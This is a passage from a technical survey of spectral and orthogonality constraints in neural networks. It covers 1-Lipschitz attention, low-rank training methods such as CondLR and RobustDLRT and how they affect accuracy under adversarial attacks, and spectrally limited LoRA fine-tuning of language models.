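They also report that the SVD form learned faster than a plain matrix at learning rates up to 0.0002 but could diverge at higher ones. A plain matrix at 0.0005 gave the best result overall. A product that started as I · I · W, with no SVD, did as well as the SVD form, which suggests that the faster learning came from multiplying several trained matrices rather than from orthogonality. Each GPU processed one sequence at a time, so the results may not carry over to normal batch sizes.

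### Certificates for transformers

None of these experiments certified a language model's predictions. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on three-layer image classifiers without attention. A classifier with a bound of 15.2 and an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619 both had about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the one with the smaller bound lost less accuracy as attacks grew stronger.

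Even the language model with a bound of 10 would give weak certificates. Text changes in whole tokens, and two perpendicular token vectors of RMS 1 differ by an RMS of 1.41, so the bound allows the next-token scores to change by an RMS of 14.1 when one token replaces another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, nearly all of that change could fall on a single score, moving it by more than 3,000.

There is a version of attention that is 1-Lipschitz by construction on bounded inputs. Furuya, in slides from 2026 on work with Murari and Schönlieb, defines the layer

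x_new = x − η · (weighted average of the vectors Ay),

where y runs over the tokens, A is a trained matrix and the weights are the softmax of the dot products x · Ay. It is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is between 0 and 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖². The average is the gradient of the function log Σ exp(x · Ay), whose second derivative is the variance of the vectors Ay. That variance lies between 0 and the largest ‖Ay‖², so the layer's slope in any direction stays between −1 and 1.

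In the three-token example, η could be at most 0.02, and raising the first token by 0.1 would move its output by only 0.015. However, attention could then shift the token by at most 0.2, even though the other tokens are at 10 and −10. The guarantee also covers only a change to x with the other tokens held fixed, while in self-attention a change to one token affects the outputs of all the others. Networks of such layers can approximate any function on a bounded set that is 1-Lipschitz in both the token and its context, but this result does not cover how well they train.

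For image classification, Menon, Franco and Günnemann chose ShiftViT, a transformer-like network that, like LipNeXt, shifts channels between positions instead of using attention. They describe the high-dimensional attention modules of transformers as one of the main obstacles to tight Lipschitz bounds.

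## 2023 to 2026: low-rank factors with bounded singular values

Networks that run on drones or satellites have to be small as well as robust. *Low-rank training* shrinks a weight matrix by limiting it to a few non-zero singular values. An n×m matrix W takes the form USVᵀ, where U is n×r, V is m×r, S is r×r, and the rank r is much smaller than n and m. Because U and V have orthonormal columns, W has the same non-zero singular values as the small core S, which doesn't have to be diagonal. The factored convolutions of Senderovich and colleagues share this property.

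The three factors hold r(n + m + r) numbers instead of the nm in W. In a 512×512 layer, r = 115 removes half of the 262,144 numbers and r = 48 removes 80%. The program never needs to build W, because it can multiply an input by Vᵀ, then S, then U.

### Why compressed networks became easier to attack

Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on MNIST with three existing low-rank methods that removed 80% of the parameters. They tracked each layer's condition number, which for a low-rank matrix is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. It grew moderately in the ordinary network, but reached about a thousand with one low-rank method and millions with the other two. They attribute this to the singular values growing very large to make up for the missing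 parameters.

Compression also made the networks easier to attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss for an image once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier was the convolutional network VGG16 and ε was 0.006, or about 1.5 of a pixel's 255 levels. The uncompressed network classified 45.9% of the attacked images correctly. A plain low-rank version classified 38.5% correctly with half the parameters removed and 29.9% with 80% removed. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only three points.

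Their argument for blaming the condition number uses relative sensitivity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. For an invertible matrix, the worst case equals the condition number. For a network, they bound the worst case by the product of the layers' condition numbers and a constant for each activation function.

This bound fails for low-rank matrices. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]] has one non-zero singular value, so its condition number is 1. It sends (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0). Raising the first coordinate to 0.02 changes the input by 1% but doubles the output, because the matrix discards the second coordinate, which makes up nearly all of the input. The bound holds only for inputs in the span of V's columns, and real inputs aren't restricted to that span. A high condition number is therefore a warning sign rather than a proven measure of vulnerability.

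### How CondLR keeps the singular values together

The algorithm of Savostianova and colleagues, CondLR, needs a rank r and a tolerance τ for each layer. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Each training step does the following:

1. It moves U in the direction −(I − UUᵀ)GVS⁻¹ and V in the direction −(I − VVᵀ)GᵀU(S⁻¹)ᵀ. The first factor in each removes movement within the span that U or V already covers, because the update of S takes care of that part.
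2. It computes a QR factorisation of the new U and of the new V, and keeps only the orthonormal factors.
3. It moves S in the direction −UᵀGV.
4. It computes the SVD of S alone, finds the root mean square s of the singular values, sets ε = τs/(2 + τ), and clips every singular value to the range from s − ε to s + ε.

Discarding the triangular factors in the second step introduces little error. With plain gradient descent, U moves perpendicular to its own columns, so UᵀU differs from I only by a term proportional to the square of the learning rate.

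After clipping, the condition number is at most (s + ε)/(s − ε). Substituting ε gives s + ε = s(2 + 2τ)/(2 + τ) and s − ε = 2s/(2 + τ), so this bound equals 1 + τ. For example, if S has singular values 3, 2 and 1 and τ = 0.1, then s = 2.16 and ε = 0.10. Clipping changes the singular values to 2.26, 2.06 and 2.06, which lowers the condition number from 3 to 1.1.

Jia clipped full matrices once per epoch, but CondLR can clip at every step because S is small. In the 512×512 layer with batches of 128, the leading terms of CondLR's operation count are about 27% of the ordinary layer's at r = 48 and about 95% at r = 115. QR and SVD have larger constant factors than multiplication, so a network with half its parameters removed may take longer to train than the original.

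The clipping also steadies training. The first step contains S⁻¹, so without it a singular value of 10⁻⁶ could magnify an update a million times. Because S is a full matrix, a gradient step on it can move W in any direction within the spans of U and V, which avoids the blocked directions that equal singular values cause when Σ is diagonal.

### What the approximation theorem proves

The main theorem in the paper concerns how closely CondLR follows the path that an uncompressed layer W(t) would take under continuous gradient descent. It makes four assumptions:

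- During a step of length λ, W(t) equals a rank-r matrix with singular values between s − ε and s + ε, plus a remainder that changes at a rate of at most η.
- CondLR starts exactly at that rank-r matrix.
- The norm of the gradient never exceeds μ.
- The learning rate λ is at most (s − ε)/(4√(2μη)).

The theorem bounds the distance between the low-rank matrix and W(λk) after k steps by 3λη, but the proof covers only the first step. If the assumptions hold for longer, the same argument gives a bound of 3kλη after k steps, and only while the total time kλ stays below the limit on λ. The proof also assumes the low-rank matrix moves along the uncompressed layer's gradient, which CondLR doesn't have, and it leaves out the clipping. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that CondLR finds a good low-rank network if one lies close to the ordinary training path, but it doesn't guarantee this for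 a whole training run or show anything about robustness.

### Accuracy under attack

The results in the published paper differ from those in Savostianova and colleagues' June 2023 preprint. The table gives accuracy under FGSM, with ε = 0.06 for LeNet5 on MNIST and ε = 0.006 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Removed | MNIST, preprint | MNIST, published | CIFAR-10, preprint | CIFAR-10, published |
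| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncompressed | 0% | 93.28% | 94.07% | 46.40% | 45.92% |
| Uncompressed, orthogonal (Cayley) | 0% | 94.97% | 94.86% | 45.08% | 45.29% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.94% | 94.00% | 38.56% | 38.49% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 95.82% | 95.80% | 41.57% | 42.92% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 96.68% | 96.77% | 52.12% | 48.78% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 96.12% | 95.98% | 48.77% | 50.17% |
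| CondLR, s fixed at 1 | 50% | 87.73% or 96.14% | 95.86% | 34.59% | 40.54% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 86.87% | 91.94% | 32.34% | 29.90% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 95.05% | 94.52% | 42.37% | 40.00% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 94.77% | 94.44% | 37.60% | 40.13% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 92.88% | 93.42% | 37.87% | 36.66% |
| CondLR, s fixed at 1 | 80% | 93.95% | 93.99% | 32.13% | 38.61% |

With half the parameters removed, networks whose singular values were kept within a narrow band did better than both the uncompressed network and networks with exactly equal singular values (τ = 0). On CIFAR-10, the published gain over the uncompressed network is three to four points, and results varied by about one point between runs. With 80% removed, every version of CondLR did worse than the uncompressed network on CIFAR-10, and the narrow band had no clear advantage over equal singular values.

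FGSM is a weak attack because it uses a single gradient. The published paper adds a ten-step attack on VGG16 that limits the Euclidean length of the change to the image. With a limit of 0.1, CondLR with τ = 0.1 and half the parameters had 67.0% accuracy, the same as the uncompressed network. With a limit of 0.3, it had 54.6% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for the uncompressed network and 20.8% for CondLR with τ = 0.

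The large gap at 0.3 is suspicious. Between lengths 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy with τ = 0.1 fell by only two points, while the uncompressed orthogonal network lost 17. An attack allowed larger perturbations should keep finding more errors, and a plateau often means that the attack is missing errors that exist. The network's scores may have grown so far apart that the loss has almost no gradient for the attack to follow. A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, would help settle whether the gap is real.

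Certified networks do better at similar perturbation lengths. The ten-step attack reduced the accuracy of CondLR with τ = 0.1 to 62.1% at length 0.13 and 59.2% at 0.16, while BRONet's certified accuracy at 0.141 is 70.6%. The two networks differ in size and training, but CondLR's results are not strong, and better attacks could lower them further.

CondLR also helped less on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. With half the parameters removed, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 91.3% to 92.7% at τ = 0.1, but accuracy under the strongest ten-step attack was 73.7%, compared with 74.4% for the uncompressed network.

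### A small condition number doesn't limit the norm

CondLR recomputes s from the current core at every step, so s can grow without limit. A layer with singular values from 100 to 110 satisfies τ = 0.1, as does one with values from 1 to 1.1. The method therefore gives no Lipschitz bound before training. Since each matrix has norm at most s + ε, one could compute a bound after training and use it to derive certified radii for a fully connected network, but Savostianova and colleagues didn't report any. For VGG16 this calculation would need a correction, because they apply the limits to reshaped kernels, whose norms can be smaller than those of the convolutions.

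Only the variant with s fixed at 1 limits the matrices' norms in advance, and it makes every non-zero singular value equal to 1. The published paper labels this variant's row "stief", after the Stiefel manifold, the set of matrices with orthonormal columns. The preprint labels it "mean" and gives two different MNIST figures for the version with half the parameters, so the table above has both.

In the published results with half the parameters removed, this variant had the best accuracy of any VGG16 network on unaltered images, at 91.4%. Under FGSM it was more accurate than the uncompressed network on MNIST but more than five points less accurate on CIFAR-10. Under the ten-step attack at 0.3 it reached only 13.9%, the lowest result at that compression. One likely reason is that ordinary training, unlike the training of certified classifiers, does not specifically reward a wide gap between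 the top scores.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, point out that any scale-free measure of a matrix needs a second number before it can limit the norm. They use the Frobenius norm. For a matrix of rank r with condition number κ, all r non-zero singular values are at least ‖W‖₂/κ, so ‖W‖_F ≥ √r · ‖W‖₂/κ and

‖W‖₂ ≤ κ · ‖W‖_F / √r.

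This simplified version of their bound also shows why low rank is risky. A matrix with Frobenius norm 10 can have a hundred singular values of 1 or four singular values of 5. The second matrix stretches its main directions five times as much, and an attacker can aim at those directions. Limiting κ prevents one of the r singular values from dominating the others, but when r is small, they must still be larger on average to give the same Frobenius norm.

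Their experiments support this explanation. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, fixed the Frobenius norm at every step, and added a penalty that concentrated the spectrum in fewer singular values. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacks lined up more closely with the leading singular directions. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, which are single perturbations that work on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm alone weakened the network against ordinary attacks but did not make it more vulnerable to universal ones. Compression still reduced robustness when they trained on attacked images.

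### Penalising the condition number instead

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, object that CondLR needs the right rank in advance, and that clipping restricts the network too strongly if the rank is wrong. Their method, RobustDLRT, adds to the loss a multiple of

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, with α² = ‖S‖²/r,

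where both norms are Frobenius norms. R is zero when all the singular values are equal, whatever their common size.

The penalty limits the condition number as follows. Let a and b be the squares of the largest and smallest singular values, and α² the average of all the squares. Then R² ≥ (a − α²)² + (α² − b)² ≥ (a − b)²/2, so a − b ≤ √2 · R. Since ln(a/b) ≤ (a − b)/b and κ² = a/b,

κ ≤ exp(R / (√2 · σᵣ²)),

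where σᵣ is the smallest singular value. This limit is known only once R and σᵣ are, so unlike clipping it promises nothing in advance.

At each step, the method doubles the rank by appending the gradients for U and V to the factors, then makes the columns orthonormal again. It trains the enlarged core with the penalty, computes its SVD, and drops the smallest singular values. A threshold determines how many it keeps, so the rank adapts separately in each layer.

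The table shows accuracy under a one-step attack with Euclidean length 0.1. UCM is a set of aerial photographs, ViT is a vision transformer, and each value is an average of ten runs.

| Data and network | Parameters removed | Uncompressed | Low-rank, no penalty | RobustDLRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCM, VGG16 | 96% | 76.4% | 72.4% | 78.7% |
| UCM, VGG11 | 95% | 78.7% | 67.6% | 73.0% |
| UCM, ViT | 88% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 85.7% |
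| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 94% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 95% | 64.2% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 75% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 69.3% |

The penalty helped in all six cases, although Schotthöfer and colleagues reported results at the best penalty strength for each network, which favours their method somewhat. VGG11 and the transformer still scored about six points below their uncompressed versions on UCM.

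The paper also reports that RobustDLRT beats CondLR on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, reaching 54.2% accuracy under attack with 94% of the parameters removed, compared with 36.7% for CondLR with 80% removed. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The CondLR figure comes from earlier work, where the uncompressed network scored 45.9%, compared with 53.7% here. That figure is also for τ = 0.5, and CondLR's best result at the same compression was 40.1%. Relative to its own uncompressed network, RobustDLRT gained half a point and CondLR's best result was about six points lower, so RobustDLRT is still ahead, but by much less.

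A test of orthonormal factors has a similar problem. When Schotthöfer and colleagues trained U, S and V freely, with the same penalty on S, VGG16 scored 73.8% under attack on UCM, compared with 78.7% for RobustDLRT. They attribute the gap to orthogonality, without which the singular values of S are not those of W. But the freely trained network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 88.6% to RobustDLRT's 94.6%. The attack lowered its accuracy by 15 points and RobustDLRT's by 16, so orthogonality improved overall accuracy here without improving resistance to the attack.

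### Compressed and fine-tuned language models

Compression can also make a network harder to attack. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed trained language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters by keeping only some of each matrix's singular values. The compressed models generally lost less accuracy on adversarially reworded sentences. This need not contradict the results for image classifiers, because dropping singular values from a finished matrix can't raise its norm or condition number, whereas training a low-rank matrix from the start allows its few singular values to grow. The loss of accuracy under attack is also a lenient measure of robustness, since it can shrink simply because ordinary accuracy has dropped.

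Low-rank matrices are also common in *fine-tuning*, which adapts a pretrained model to a new task. The standard method, LoRA, freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains a low-rank update BᵀA, with no limit on its size. Wang and colleagues limit the update's singular values with the formula described earlier. If the update has norm at most δ, the new matrix has norm at most ‖W₀‖₂ + δ. This limits how far fine-tuning can change the layer, but not how sensitive the pretrained model already was. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks.

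They measured less forgetting and steadier training. They fine-tuned an image transformer, trained on ImageNet, to read house numbers. With LoRA and two of its variants, ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80% to below 10%. With a limit on the sum of the update's singular values, the model kept most of its ImageNet accuracy and still learned the new task. AdaLoRA, which *PoLAR* (2025) describes as an SVD-type update with a penalty that keeps its factors nearly orthogonal, caused less forgetting than LoRA but still a lot. Limiting the size of the update therefore seems to matter more here than making its factors orthogonal.

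Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters for mathematics at three learning rates. Their method scored 87.1%, 85.4% and 83.3% on school-level problems, while LoRA scored 86.2% at the two lower rates and failed at the highest. Limiting the singular values added about 5% to memory use and 9% to training time. But the limit was loose in their standard language-model setup, which allows the singular values of a rank-128 update to sum to 128, so a single one could come close to 128.

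Newer methods use orthogonality and spectral limits for other purposes. *OrthoGeoLoRA* (2026) writes the update as BΣAᵀ and builds the orthonormal factors B and A from Householder reflections, mainly to stop the update from collapsing to an even lower rank. *CRMA* (2026) is designed for models that learn a series of tasks. It builds spectral bounds into the architecture because earlier work had linked collapsing spectra to such models losing their ability to learn.
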